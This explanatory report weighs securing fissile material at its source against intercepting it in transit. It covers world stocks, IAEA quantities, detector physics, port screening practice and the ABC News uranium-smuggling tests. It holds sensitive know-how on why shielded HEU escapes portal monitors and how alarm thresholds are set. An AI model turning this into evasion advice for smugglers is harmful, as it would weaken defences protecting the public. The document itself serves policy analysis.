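# Securing Nuclear Material at Its Source Versus Catching It in Transit

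## Nuclear material, bomb plots and the two places to stop them

Nuclear terrorism, in the strict sense, is the detonation of a nuclear explosive by a non-state group. The group could steal a finished weapon, or steal the material for one and build a crude device. A "dirty bomb" instead uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a National Academies study for the US Congress, considers a dirty bomb attack more likely, because the ingredients are easier to get, but far less deadly. The study foresees no imminent attack with a nuclear explosive. The concern comes from the scale of the harm. In *Securing Nuclear Stockpiles Worldwide*, the Harvard nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn estimates that a bomb somewhat smaller than the one dropped on Hiroshima could kill half a million people in midtown Manhattan on a working day.

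Any nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction and in practice is either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium. Governments can keep this material out of a terrorist group's hands at two points. Source security means guarding the material where it is held, keeping account of it, gathering it into fewer sites or eliminating it, all before any theft. Interdiction means finding and seizing the material after it has left authorised control, using radiation detectors, police work or intelligence.

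Many specialists hold that securing nuclear material at its source is worth far more than trying to intercept it in transit. No terrorist group can plausibly make fissile material, so a group without access to existing stocks cannot build a nuclear bomb. Once thieves have stolen enough for a bomb, however, it is a small, weakly radioactive object that could be anywhere.

Bunn is the leading advocate of this view. In *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, Bunn (2009) accepts that the defence needs several layers but finds the "greatest policy leverage" in the first one, preventing theft. He writes, figuratively, that the problem of recovery "multiplies a thousandfold" after a theft. He compares the later layers to searches for needles in haystacks, but in the same chapter he also recommends investment in better border detection, closer police and intelligence cooperation,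 and stings in which officers pose as buyers or sellers of nuclear material. Critics such as the security scholar Michael Levi differ with him over how much weight each layer deserves, and put more on the chance that a plot fails at some later step.

### The two materials

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, classes uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235 as highly enriched and treats it as material that a weapon maker could use without further enrichment. Weapon-grade uranium usually exceeds 90 per cent, but uranium between 20 per cent and weapon grade is also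 a security risk. In 2009 Bunn objected to programmes that had upgraded security only at sites with uranium enriched to 80 per cent or more.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) explains that reactors make it when the uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons. It leaves the reactor inside spent fuel, mixed with highly radioactive waste products, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it chemically. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. The plutonium in ordinary power-reactor fuel is 50–60 per cent plutonium-239 and is still usable in a weapon, so separated civilian plutonium needs guarding too.

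Making HEU or plutonium requires industrial plants. Kristensen and Korda list significant enrichment plants in 14 states and reprocessing plants in ten. Japan began building its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and now plans to start it in 2027, but Rokkasho is a large commercial plant, and a single bomb would require less. North Korea is a fairer comparison. With a government's resources and its own reactor and reprocessing plant, it has an estimated 40 kg of plutonium left after six nuclear tests. According to Bunn, the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, spent more than 90 per cent of its effort on producing the material. The National Academies committee says that building and operating such plants is beyond non-state groups, and that getting enough HEU is the hardest step in making an improvised bomb.

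The difficulty of the remaining steps is less certain. Bunn cites repeated government studies concluding that a technically sophisticated group with the material might well be able to make a crude bomb. *Nuclear Terrorism* (Medalia, 2005), a review for the US Congress, found that many experts held this view about HEU but that opinion was divided on plutonium. These are judgements about an event that has never happened. In 2009, Bunn knew of no convincing evidence that any terrorist group had obtained either the material or the expertise. If the sceptics are right that a device is hard to build, the overall risk is lower, but fissile material is still the one ingredient with no substitute.

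### How little a bomb takes

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. This is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. For uranium, that means about 28 kg of metal at 90 per cent enrichment or 125 kg at 20 per cent. Uranium is about nineteen times as dense as water, so 28 kg of it would fill about a litre and a half.

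Official writers often present these numbers as minimums. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warns in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) that terrorists could use "as little as" 25 kg of weapon-grade HEU or 8 kg of plutonium. George Moore calls that reading incorrect in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025). The values exist to determine how often inspectors must visit a site, and the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted the same figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and its member states would resist the cost. A loss of slightly less than 8 kg should therefore still cause concern.

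### How much there is, and where

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, produces the most widely used estimates. According to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Based on the IAEA's planning figures for the material needed per bomb, that is enough for more than 40,000 uranium bombs and about 70,000 plutonium bombs. Kristensen and Korda break the stocks down by country. Their plutonium total is slightly lower because they count some civilian plutonium differently.

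| Holder | HEU (tonnes) | of which in or available for weapons | Separated plutonium (tonnes) | of which in or available for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 672 | 193 | 88 |
| United States | 476 | 361 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| France | 29 | 25 | 105 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 | 120 | 3.2 |
| China | 14 | 14 | 3 | 2.9 |
| India | 6 | – | 12 | 0.7 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
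| Japan | not listed separately | – | 44.4 | – |
| World | 1,240 | 1,100 | 565 | 140 |

Russia and the United States hold more than nine tenths of the HEU, most of it military. Three quarters of the plutonium lies outside weapon programmes, with large civilian stocks in Britain, France, Russia and Japan. Some of these figures are uncertain. The estimate for Russia's military HEU could be off by 120 tonnes either way, enough for more than 4,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. That margin reflects what outsiders do not know about Soviet production. Russia's own custodians may have much more accurate records, but outsiders can seldom check. International inspectors cover less than 1 per cent of the world's HEU and under a third of its separated plutonium, so the security of most fissile material depends on the state that owns it.

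Iran shows how quickly the position can change. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, nearly ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites that June and again in early 2026. By March 2026 Kristensen and Korda recorded the material as no longer under safeguards.

The number of places to guard is limited. The National Academies committee counted 22 countries with at least a kilogram of HEU or separated plutonium, and about 85 facilities still operating with HEU, 56 of them in Russia. Another 32 countries, and Taiwan, have given up all their HEU. Border defences have more ground to cover. Medalia put the land and water borders of the United States alone at nearly 20,000 miles. This contrast is a large part of the case for securing material at its source, but efforts to shrink the stocks have slowed.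 Civilian plutonium grew by 51 tonnes in the decade before the committee reported. IPFM records that the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025, and that Russia formally left the two countries' plutonium disposal agreement that October.

Tonnage is a poor guide to the risk of theft. Bunn argues that the risk at any site depends on the quantity and quality of the material, the strength of the security, and the capabilities of the likely thieves, and that most of the danger comes from a few sites where security is too weak for the material and the threat. In 2009 he placed Pakistan alongside Russia among the highest risks because the threats in Pakistan were so severe, even though its stock is less than a hundredth the size of Russia's and he believed it was heavily guarded. His other priority was research reactors that ran on HEU, many with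 only minimal security.

### The steps of a plot

Medalia divides a nuclear plot into two parts, acquiring a bomb and delivering it. For a group that starts without a finished weapon, dividing the plot into five steps makes it clearer where each defence applies.

1. Acquire the material. The group steals it, buys it from a thief or receives it from a state. Source security works at this step.
2. Move it to a place of work, perhaps across several borders. Interdiction begins here, with border detectors, police and informants.
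3. Build a device. Radiation detectors at the border are of little use by now, but police and intelligence services may still find the group through its recruits, purchases or contacts.
4. Deliver the device to its target. If the group built it abroad, it has to cross a border, and the searchers get another chance.
5. Detonate it. Once the bomb has gone off, governments can only care for the survivors and try to trace the material to its origin.

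Real plots could depart from this order. Thieves who took a complete weapon could skip the third step, and a group that stole material in the country it meant to attack might never meet a border guard. The time available for interdiction could also be short. The IAEA assumes that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium or HEU metal into finished weapon components in seven to ten days, or in one to three weeks if it started from pure compounds. Those estimates exclude transport and final assembly and assume that every facility is ready and tested. A terrorist group would probably need longer, but a search that starts weeks after a theft may still be too late.

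US officials call this approach "layered defense". They try to block the group at successive steps because they think many layers give a better chance of success than one or two. Source security is the only layer that works before the material is loose. According to the National Academies committee, a terrorist nuclear attack would require a state's complicity, a failure of its controls or the collapse of the state itself. Better locks and inventories address failed controls and may hold for a time in a collapsing state, but they do nothing about a government that chooses to hand material over. Bunn thinks such a choice is highly unlikely, because investigators might trace the material to its source and the regime would then face overwhelming retaliation.

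### Two meanings of "in transit"

In discussions of nuclear theft, "in transit" refers to two situations that call for different defences. One is an authorised shipment, in which a truck, train or ship carries material between two licensed sites, with an owner, a planned route and guards. Protecting these shipments is part of source security because the material has not been stolen yet. Bunn counted hundreds of shipments of nuclear weapons or potential bomb material every year and judged that they are most vulnerable to open, violent theft during transport. Accordingly, American help to Russia after the Cold War covered shipments as well as buildings, as GAO records.

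The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material has gone out of regulatory control. By the end of 2025, states had reported 4,626 incidents, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. A much-quoted statistic is that more than half the thefts since 1993, and nearly 70 per cent of those in the past decade, took place during authorised transport (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). Few of these thefts may have involved material that could go into a bomb. Feder (2026), in *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, reports that only 14 per cent of all incidents in the database concerned nuclear material of any kind, a category that includes uranium far below weapon grade. The figures make a good case for guarding shipments of radioactive material, but they do not measure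 how often thieves take HEU or plutonium from a convoy.

The other situation is smuggling, when thieves or their customers move stolen material. Interdiction has to work during this kind of transit. The smuggler chooses the route, the vehicle and the day, and files no honest description of the cargo. Unless someone informs on the smugglers, searchers depend on detecting whatever radiation escapes the package.

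## Why highly enriched uranium is hard to detect

Most radiation detectors at borders are passive, meaning they only record the radiation that comes out of the cargo. Unshielded plutonium emits enough for them to detect it fairly well. HEU emits far fewer neutrons, and most of its gamma rays never leave the metal. This weakens the case for interdiction because experts think a terrorist group could more easily make a bomb from HEU than from plutonium.

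### From the material to the alarm

Uranium and plutonium atoms are unstable and give off radiation as they decay. Most of this radiation is alpha particles, which a sheet of paper can stop, as Katz (2014) notes in *Scanning of Vehicles for Nuclear Materials*, a review of screening methods. Two other kinds, gamma rays and neutrons, can get out of a package. Gamma rays are high-energy photons, identical to X-rays of the same energy. Neutrons are uncharged particles that some heavy atoms release when they split spontaneously.

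Gamma rays and neutrons leave the material in every direction, so a detector twice as far away intercepts a quarter as many. Any matter in between absorbs or scatters some of them, and each further layer removes the same fraction of what is left. The number that the detector records per second, *S*, is therefore roughly

*S* = *N* × ε × *A* / (4π*r*²) × e^(−μ*x*)

where *N* is the number of gamma rays or neutrons that the material emits per second, *A* is the area of the detector, *r* is its distance and ε is the share of arriving particles that it records. The last term is the exponential loss in matter of depth *x*. The value of μ depends on the matter and also on the energy of the radiation.

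The detector also counts radiation from the ground, from cosmic rays and from ordinary goods such as bananas, cat litter and concrete. If this background averages *B* counts per second, a measurement lasting *t* seconds collects about *Bt* of them, with a random variation of about √(*Bt*). The hidden material adds *St*. It stands out only if that addition is large compared with the random variation, so the operator needs a high value of

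*k* = *St* / √(*Bt*) = *S* × √(*t*/*B*)

An alarm set to sound at *k* = 3 will go off by chance for about one innocent container in 700. A lower threshold would catch weaker sources, but it would also stop more traffic. Katz puts the tolerable rate of false alarms below 1 per cent and preferably below 0.1 per cent, because more than ten million containers enter the United States each year and inspectors have to pull aside, open and unload each suspect container.

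Even small losses of signal take disproportionately more counting time or detector area to offset. Doubling the distance cuts *S* to a quarter, so the detector needs sixteen times as long to reach the same *k*. A larger detector collects more background as well as more signal, so quadrupling its area only doubles *k*. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (Hayes, 2017) describes similar practical difficulties at borders: too little radiation may escape, the vehicle may pass too quickly, and natural radioactivity causes frequent false alarms.

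The formula assumes that the operator knows the average background. In a queue of lorries this is only partly true, since every load has its own natural radioactivity and blocks some of the radiation from the ground. A longer measurement reduces the random variation but not these differences between loads.

### Neutrons

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium differ most in how many neutrons they emit. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2010), a review for the US Congress, reports that a kilogram of HEU emits 3 neutrons per second and a kilogram of plutonium emits about 60,000. It treats 26 kg of HEU or 5 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. At those amounts, the HEU emits about 78 neutrons per second and the plutonium about 300,000, nearly four thousand times as many.

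Highly enriched uranium emits few neutrons. Uranium-235 atoms rarely split spontaneously, and most of the neutrons come from the small amount of uranium-238 left after enrichment. Reactor-made plutonium, by contrast, always contains some plutonium-240, which emits 920 neutrons per second per gram according to Hayes. A plutonium-240 share of about 6.5 per cent is enough to account for the figure of 60,000 neutrons per second per kilogram of plutonium.

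Neutrons are rare in most places, which makes them a good warning of plutonium. *X-Radiography of Cargo Containers* (Katz, Blanpied and colleagues, 2007) estimates that cosmic rays produce about 3,000 neutrons per second in a 30-tonne cargo. The plutonium would multiply that rate a hundredfold, but the HEU would raise it by less than 3 per cent.

If detectors beside a lorry recorded 2 per cent of these neutrons for five seconds, and nothing absorbed any on the way, they would count about 300 from the background, give or take 17. The plutonium would add 30,000 and the HEU about eight. For the HEU to reach *k* = 3, the lorry would have to stand there for nearly four minutes, and the operator would need to know that load's normal background to within 3 per cent.

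A sea crossing gives detectors much more time. Katz simulated small, cheap neutron detectors fixed inside the walls of a container for about twelve days. With 5 kg of plutonium in the container, a single detector recorded 340 counts, against 0.6 from cosmic rays alone. When 26 containers without nuclear material surrounded it, their contents reflected neutrons back and the count rose to 1,600, against a background of 1.7. Unshielded plutonium was thus easy to find, but adding a neutron shield to the simulation reduced the signal below the background. Even unshielded HEU would go undetected. Scaling Katz's result by the Congressional Research Service's emission figure gives less than one count in the twelve days for 26 kg of HEU.

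### Gamma rays and uranium-232

By Katz's figures, 25 kg of HEU produces about a billion gamma rays per second, more than twice as many as 8 kg of plutonium. But most gamma rays from uranium-235 have an energy of only about 185,000 electronvolts (185 keV), less than half the typical energy of those from plutonium. Dense matter readily absorbs gamma rays of such low energy, and uranium is one of the densest metals, so most of them stop inside it and only those that start near its surface escape. Other cargo, the container walls and any deliberate shielding absorb many of those that escape.

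Katz concludes that passive detection of HEU is "far beyond the realm of possibility". Hayes is less absolute, writing that passive detection would take very large detector arrays, whereas detecting plutonium appears feasible.

Some HEU is easier to find because it contains traces of uranium-232, an isotope that forms when uranium spends time in a reactor. Uranium-232 decays through several steps to thallium-208, which emits a gamma ray of 2.614 million electronvolts (MeV), about fourteen times the energy of the main uranium-235 ray. The Congressional Research Service describes the thallium-208 ray as distinctive and highly penetrating. Most American and Russian HEU contains some uranium-232 because the two countries enriched uranium recovered from military reactor fuel. The quantities are tiny, often less than one part per billion, and some HEU has none.

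In *Detecting Nuclear Smuggling* (Scientific American, 2008), Thomas Cochran and Matthew McKinzie, scientists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculated how much difference traces of uranium-232 make. At two metres from lightly shielded HEU, the calculated radiation dose rate was less than 5 per cent of the natural background without uranium-232, and less than 10 per cent with 0.2 parts per billion of it. Much of the dose from unshielded HEU came from low-energy rays, which even light shielding absorbs. They concluded that neither the portal monitors then in use nor the more advanced model that the US government planned to buy would reliably detect HEU near the middle of a container.

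By the relation above, a signal of 5 per cent exceeds three times the random variation once the detector has collected 3,600 background counts, which a large panel can do in seconds. But readings from innocent loads can easily differ from one another by more than 5 per cent, so an operator who set the alarm that low would stop a great many of them. Dose is also not quite the same as the number of counts in a detector, so the calculation is a better guide to how faint the signal is than to how any one machine would perform.

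Better detectors can reduce confusion with innocent cargo. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so an instrument that measures those energies can identify the source. The plastic in most large detectors is cheap and catches many gamma rays, but it blurs their energies together. High-purity germanium crystals separate the energies sharply, but they are small and expensive and need cooling to very low temperatures. A good instrument lowers *B* by counting only within a narrow band of energies, but it cannot recover gamma rays that the uranium or the cargo has absorbed.

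Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is hard to detect even when nobody is hiding it. Inspectors verifying an arms control agreement may have a declared object in front of them, a cooperative owner and hours to work. Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues (2026) write in *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* that even then, confirming the presence of HEU from its own gamma rays remains a challenge, and that it emits too few neutrons to help much.

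### Searching for density

Because HEU is so weakly radioactive, many researchers have looked for other properties that could reveal it. Uranium is extremely dense, and its atomic number, the number of protons in each nucleus, is 92, higher than that of any metal in ordinary trade. Both properties make it opaque to X-rays. In radiography, a machine sends a beam of X-rays or gamma rays through the container and records how much gets through. A lump of uranium or plutonium appears as a small, very dark spot. A lead shield used to absorb the material's radiation also appears in the image and makes the spot larger, so more shielding is easier to see.

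An X-ray beam has to be energetic enough to cross a loaded container. Katz and colleagues calculate that only about one in six million low-energy X-rays would get through a typical heavy load, compared with about one in seven at several MeV. High energies also improve the contrast between heavy and medium elements. In one of Katz's examples, a piece of plutonium lets through about a fiftieth as much of a 5 MeV beam as the same depth of iron.

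Katz and colleagues simulated an X-ray scan of a container holding a 5 kg ball of plutonium and 30 tonnes of iron, arranged in 230 pieces to resemble a shipment of engine blocks. The X-rays came from a 10 MeV electron accelerator. The plutonium stood out as a compact peak of absorption, and they estimated that a scan would take a few seconds. Some cargo would be too opaque to see through, and inspectors would have to open it, which Katz and colleagues consider acceptable as long as such containers are few. In their view, the scanner has to pick out every container that might hold a weapon and clear nearly all the others, but it does not have to prove that a weapon is present.

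An X-ray scanner can clear nearly all harmless containers only if few of them carry objects that resemble nuclear material. Henderson (2019), in *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats*, examined 122,500 X-ray images of containers that had entered a European port by rail. He simulated how various nuclear objects would look in the same 6 MeV scanner, then counted the containers that held something at least as large and dense. For the core of a nuclear device, or a ball of HEU just short of a critical mass (the amount that sustains a chain reaction by itself), the share was between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent, depending on the container's size and how the object was measured. For a ball of plutonium just short of critical, it was 10 per cent of long containers and 40 per cent of short ones, because a critical mass of plutonium is much smaller.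 Small samples of either metal looked like ordinary cargo.

HEU is harder than plutonium to find with a passive detector, but a bomb's worth of HEU is bulkier than the equivalent plutonium and so easier to notice in an X-ray image. Henderson therefore recommends using existing scanners alongside passive detectors, which would catch unshielded plutonium by the neutrons it emits.

A rate of 2 per cent, or 200,000 of ten million containers a year, is within the 3 per cent that Henderson gives as the usual aim of cargo security schemes but well above Katz's ceiling of 1 per cent. Henderson thinks that simple improvements, such as having the software ignore parts of the container's frame, could bring the rate for the larger objects below 1 per cent. The result is encouraging, but the nuclear objects were simulated. All the images also came from one stream of trade, which may not represent a port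 that serves a mine and handles dense loads all day.

Some scanners are designed to identify a material as well as measure its density. A dual-energy scanner uses two beams and compares how much of each gets through, since the ratio depends partly on atomic number. *Fundamental Limitations of Dual Energy X-ray Scanners* (Lalor and Danagoulian, 2023) shows that this method has a limit that better detectors cannot remove. The method relies on pair production, in which a photon turns into an electron and a positron. Heavy atoms absorb high-energy photons largely in this way, and the process becomes more common as the energy rises. But heavy atoms also absorb low-energy photons very strongly through the photoelectric effect, which pushes the ratio back the other way. As a result, two different materials in different amounts can give exactly the same pair of readings. With the 6 and 4 MeV beams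 common in commercial machines, plutonium (atomic number 94) can give the same readings as an element with an atomic number as low as 66.

A scanner of this kind could still, in principle, show that cargo contains heavy elements. These include tungsten and lead as well as uranium, so an inspector would have to find out which was present.

Muons offer another way to look for dense material. These particles form when cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere, and about one per minute passes through each square centimetre at sea level. They cross a loaded lorry easily, but atomic nuclei deflect them slightly, and heavy nuclei deflect them more. The typical angle grows with the square root of the ratio of the material's thickness to its radiation length, which is 1.86 cm for iron and 0.31 cm for uranium. Uranium therefore deflects muons about two and a half times as much as the same thickness of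 iron. Detectors above and below the vehicle record each muon's path in and out, and a computer calculates where the large deflections occurred.

Hayes describes experiments in which muon scanners could distinguish a 10 cm cube of tungsten from one of steel in a minute. A busy port can allow about that long, since a crane moves a container roughly every 75 seconds. Muon scanners add no radiation, but their operators cannot increase the number of muons, so smaller objects take longer to find. Katz still names muon imaging and high-energy X-rays as the two promising methods, because both can reveal the shield if they miss what is inside it.

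### Provoking a signal

High density can make an object suspicious, but it cannot prove that the object is fissile. Active interrogation can come closer to proof. The operator fires neutrons or energetic gamma rays into the cargo. If they strike uranium or plutonium, they split some of the atoms, which release new neutrons and gamma rays that detectors can measure. In the relation above, the beam raises *N* far beyond the natural rate.

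Most neutrons from fission appear at once, while the beam is still swamping the detectors. A small share come later, from fission fragments that take between a fraction of a second and about a minute to decay. These delayed neutrons are the most distinctive part of the response, because they arrive after the beam has gone and very little apart from fission produces neutrons on that timescale.

*Demonstration of active neutron interrogation of special nuclear materials* (Favalli, Henzlova and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used these delayed neutrons to detect uranium with a single neutron pulse. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, the team fired a powerful laser at a thin plastic foil, which drove a burst of particles into a piece of beryllium and produced a neutron pulse lasting about a billionth of a second. Three uranium samples of about 900 g each, enriched to 12, 38 and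 66 per cent, all gave a clear signal, while an identical detector without a sample did not. Each sample sat inside its detector, which made detection far easier than it would be in a container full of goods, and the laser could fire only about once every 90 minutes. The team points to newer lasers that fire up to ten times a second, but presents its work as a laboratory proof of concept.

Zalavadia and colleagues used a neutron beam differently. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at a few particular energies, so a beam that passes through uranium has gaps at those energies. They measured the gaps by timing the neutrons over a two-metre flight. For a foil of about 100 g of HEU, the method gave an enrichment of 94.6 per cent, with an uncertainty of 4.8 points; the true value was 93.2 per cent. It required two hours of data collection and underestimated the uranium's mass by about a quarter.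 An inspector checking a declared object might accept those limits, but the method is too slow for a port that handles a container every 75 seconds.

Katz doubts that active interrogation can solve the smuggling problem. Even if the beam reaches the uranium, shielding can absorb the neutrons that come back. Safety and cost are further obstacles, and the technology has been slow to come into use. In 2008 Cochran and McKinzie reported that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had a neutron-based prototype and hoped to have a system ready for commercial evaluation by 2009. Ten years later, Henderson wrote that no specialised system for identifying nuclear material in cargo was widely used. The best-established methods are still the ones that American Scientist's *Detecting Illicit Nuclear Materials* (2005) described: passive monitors, X-ray images and hand-held instruments for checking an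 alarm.

### Field trials in 2025 and 2026

A conventional X-ray scanner gives one main view of a container, in which one object can hide another. MULTISCAN 3D, a European Union project that ran from 2021 to 2025, built a scanner that views a container from several directions and reconstructs its contents in three dimensions, which should help to separate a compact, dense lump from the clutter around it. According to *New static 3D X-ray scans improve container inspections at ports*, a report by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the team tested the scanner under realistic conditions at an industrial site near Paris.

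Muon scanning has also moved into use. *Anomaly Detection in Operational Muon Cargo Inspection with Real Scan Data* (Bueno Rodriguez, 2026), presented at a conference in June 2026, reports the first operational deployment of a neural network that looks for anomalies in muon scans of sea containers. *SilentBorder2* (Barnes, 2026), presented at the same conference, describes a new EU project that will add artificial sources of muons to the natural supply, which could shorten the scans. Both deal with cargo inspection in general. The measurements on enriched uranium from the same two years, by Favalli and colleagues and by Zalavadia and colleagues, took place in laboratories, with small samples close to the equipment.

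## Radiation screening at ports and borders

The standard instrument at ports and border posts is the radiation portal monitor, a fixed detector that measures the radiation from people, vehicles or cargo as they pass. It is simpler than the muon scanners and neutron beams that researchers are developing. Concern about smuggled bombs dates back to at least 1946, when a questioner at a closed Senate hearing asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer how inspectors could find an atomic bomb on its way into New York. He answered that they would need a screwdriver to open every crate.

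### A container's path through a port

Screening starts with paperwork. Under the Container Security Initiative, American customs officers at 61 foreign ports review the cargo documents for more than 80 per cent of the containers bound for the United States, and an algorithm picks out high-risk shipments. According to the National Academies committee, officers scan a fraction of one per cent of containers before loading and inspect about 3 per cent on arrival.

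This kind of targeting suits drugs better than nuclear material. *Combating nuclear smuggling?*, a study of seaports based on interviews and an anonymous survey of people who plan or run their detection systems, points out that there are too few nuclear cases to reveal a pattern. Drug smugglers also send many loads and can tolerate losing some, so their habits may be a poor guide to how a group with a single shipment would behave. The documents are often unreliable too. When the National Cargo Bureau, an American safety body, opened 500 containers that inspectors would normally have left alone, 55 per cent broke the safety rules.

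Portal monitors detect radiation from the container itself, so they do not depend on the documents. A lorry carries the container past the detectors, usually in less than a minute, and an alarm sounds if they register neutrons or the gamma-ray count exceeds a set threshold. Coverage varies widely between ports. About half the survey's respondents said that more than 80 per cent of imports at their port received some form of radiation scan, while about a third put the share below 20 per cent.

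A container proceeds unless it sets off an alarm. If it does, an officer checks whether the way the radiation count rose and fell as the container passed fits the declared cargo. A long, even rise fits a load of granite, while a sharp spike could mean that someone has put a compact radioactive source among the goods.

An officer who still cannot explain the alarm sends the container to a separate area for a second inspection. There a colleague spends about 20 minutes walking around it with a hand-held instrument that identifies isotopes, and may also X-ray it. If the alarm remains unexplained, radiation specialists may have the container unpacked. One estimate is that five inspectors need more than three hours to empty a 40-foot container.

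Most containers are released at one of these stages. When officers find undeclared radioactive material, they hold it at or near the port and call the police and the nuclear regulator. Most ports then try to send it back to the country it came from, but few carriers are both licensed and willing to transport it. Several study participants said that officials work out the response afresh each time.

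Many alarms never lead to the second inspection. Nearly a fifth of respondents said that fewer than 1 per cent of alarms at their port did, and nearly a quarter said that between 1 and 10 per cent did. At those ports, one officer usually makes the decision by comparing a graph with a cargo list. That may be enough to find a strong source that endangers dock workers, but it is a weak check for HEU, whose faint signal may not stand out.

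### Why bananas and cat litter set off alarms

Many ordinary goods are slightly radioactive and can set off alarms. Bananas contain potassium, and about one potassium atom in 8,500 is radioactive potassium-40. About a tenth of potassium-40 decays produce a gamma ray of 1.46 MeV, roughly eight times the energy of the main ray from uranium-235, so a good share of these rays escape the cargo. Twenty tonnes of bananas contain about 70 kg of potassium and emit more than 200,000 such rays per second. Cat litter is often made of clay, which contains potassium and traces of uranium and thorium. Granite, glass and concrete cause alarms for similar reasons, and so do legal shipments of radioactive sources for hospitals and industry.

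Port officials call an alarm "innocent" when the radiation is real but the cargo is legitimate. They use "false alarm" only for alarms caused by a malfunction or a chance fluctuation in background radiation. The result is much the same for the officer on duty, and many writers call both kinds false alarms.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated in 2006 that naturally radioactive goods and legal radioactive sources made up about 4 per cent of American container imports. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using data from more than 30 countries, found in 2017 that seaport monitors gave an alarm for just over 1.5 per cent of traffic on average. Scientific American reported in 2008 that some American sites had several hundred alarms a day.

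Ports can reduce alarms by raising the threshold, and they have a commercial reason to do so because shipping lines favour terminals with a fast turnaround. Just under half the respondents in *Combating nuclear smuggling?* said they set the threshold mainly to meet a target alarm rate. Only a third said they based it on the radiation from the material they were looking for. A monitor set to keep traffic moving may still detect a stray industrial source but is likely to miss HEU.

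### An invented example: one bomb in ten million containers

The rarity of nuclear smuggling creates a further difficulty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million containers enter a country in a year and that one of them holds stolen HEU. The monitors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, which is generous if the HEU is shielded, and they raise an alarm for 1 per cent of harmless containers, or about 100,000 a year.

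The harmless containers produce 100,000 false alarms. The real shipment produces, on average, half an alarm. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

0.5 / (100,000 + 0.5) ≈ 1 / 200,000

An officer could investigate alarms for an entire career without finding one caused by smuggled nuclear material. If smugglers made one attempt every ten years instead of every year, one alarm in two million would be real.

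Even monitors that never missed the HEU would raise this ratio only to one in 100,000. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to one in 20,000, which is why buyers of detectors care so much about false alarms.

Screening can still be useful despite this ratio. Before the scan, the chance that a particular container held the HEU was one in ten million, and an alarm raises that chance fiftyfold. Following up the alarms is also practical if the second inspection is quick. At 20 minutes each, 100,000 inspections take about 33,000 hours, which is a year's work for some 20 officers. Unpacking every suspect container would take 1.5 million hours, a year's work for nearly 900 officers.

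A port depends on the second inspection to clear almost every container that sets off an alarm, but still stop one carrying highly enriched uranium (HEU). The overall chance of catching the HEU is the chance that the first scan raises an alarm multiplied by the chance that the second inspection identifies the material. If the first scan has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the HEU and the hand-held instrument recognises it four times in five, the overall chance is 40 per cent. If officers dismiss 99 alarms in 100 without a second inspection, the overall chance falls below 1 per cent, unless the profile on the screen happens to reveal the shipment.

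### The ABC News tests

The American broadcaster ABC News tried twice in the early 2000s to get uranium past US customs. Thomas Cochran and Matthew McKinzie, the Natural Resources Defense Council scientists whose dose calculations appear above, helped with both attempts and described them in Scientific American. The council supplied a 6.8 kg cylinder of depleted uranium, about the size of a drinks can. Depleted uranium remains after an enrichment plant has removed most of the uranium-235. It is useless for a nuclear explosive but chemically almost identical to HEU.

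In the summer of 2002 the journalists took the cylinder by train from Vienna to Istanbul, where they put it into a shipping container bound for New York. They saw no radiation detectors on the train journey. American customs officers marked the container as high risk, partly because of where it came from, and examined it more closely than most, but they did not find the uranium. ABC broadcast the story on the first anniversary of the September 11 attacks. A year later the team sent the cylinder from Jakarta to Long Beach, California. Customs again selected the container for screening but let it through.

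According to Physics Today's *Detectors could miss bomb-grade uranium at ports, group warns* (2008), customs officials objected that the test had used depleted uranium and insisted that their monitors would have found the cylinder if it had been HEU. Unshielded HEU does give a higher radiation dose than depleted uranium, so their objection has some merit.

Cochran and McKinzie answered that even light shielding removes most of this difference. In their calculations, lightly shielded HEU with no uranium-232 gave a lower dose than depleted uranium with the same shielding. HEU with two parts per billion of uranium-232 gave about the same dose, and roughly half of Russia's HEU may contain less than a tenth of that concentration. They concluded that depleted uranium was a fair substitute for HEU and that the monitors would have missed actual HEU.

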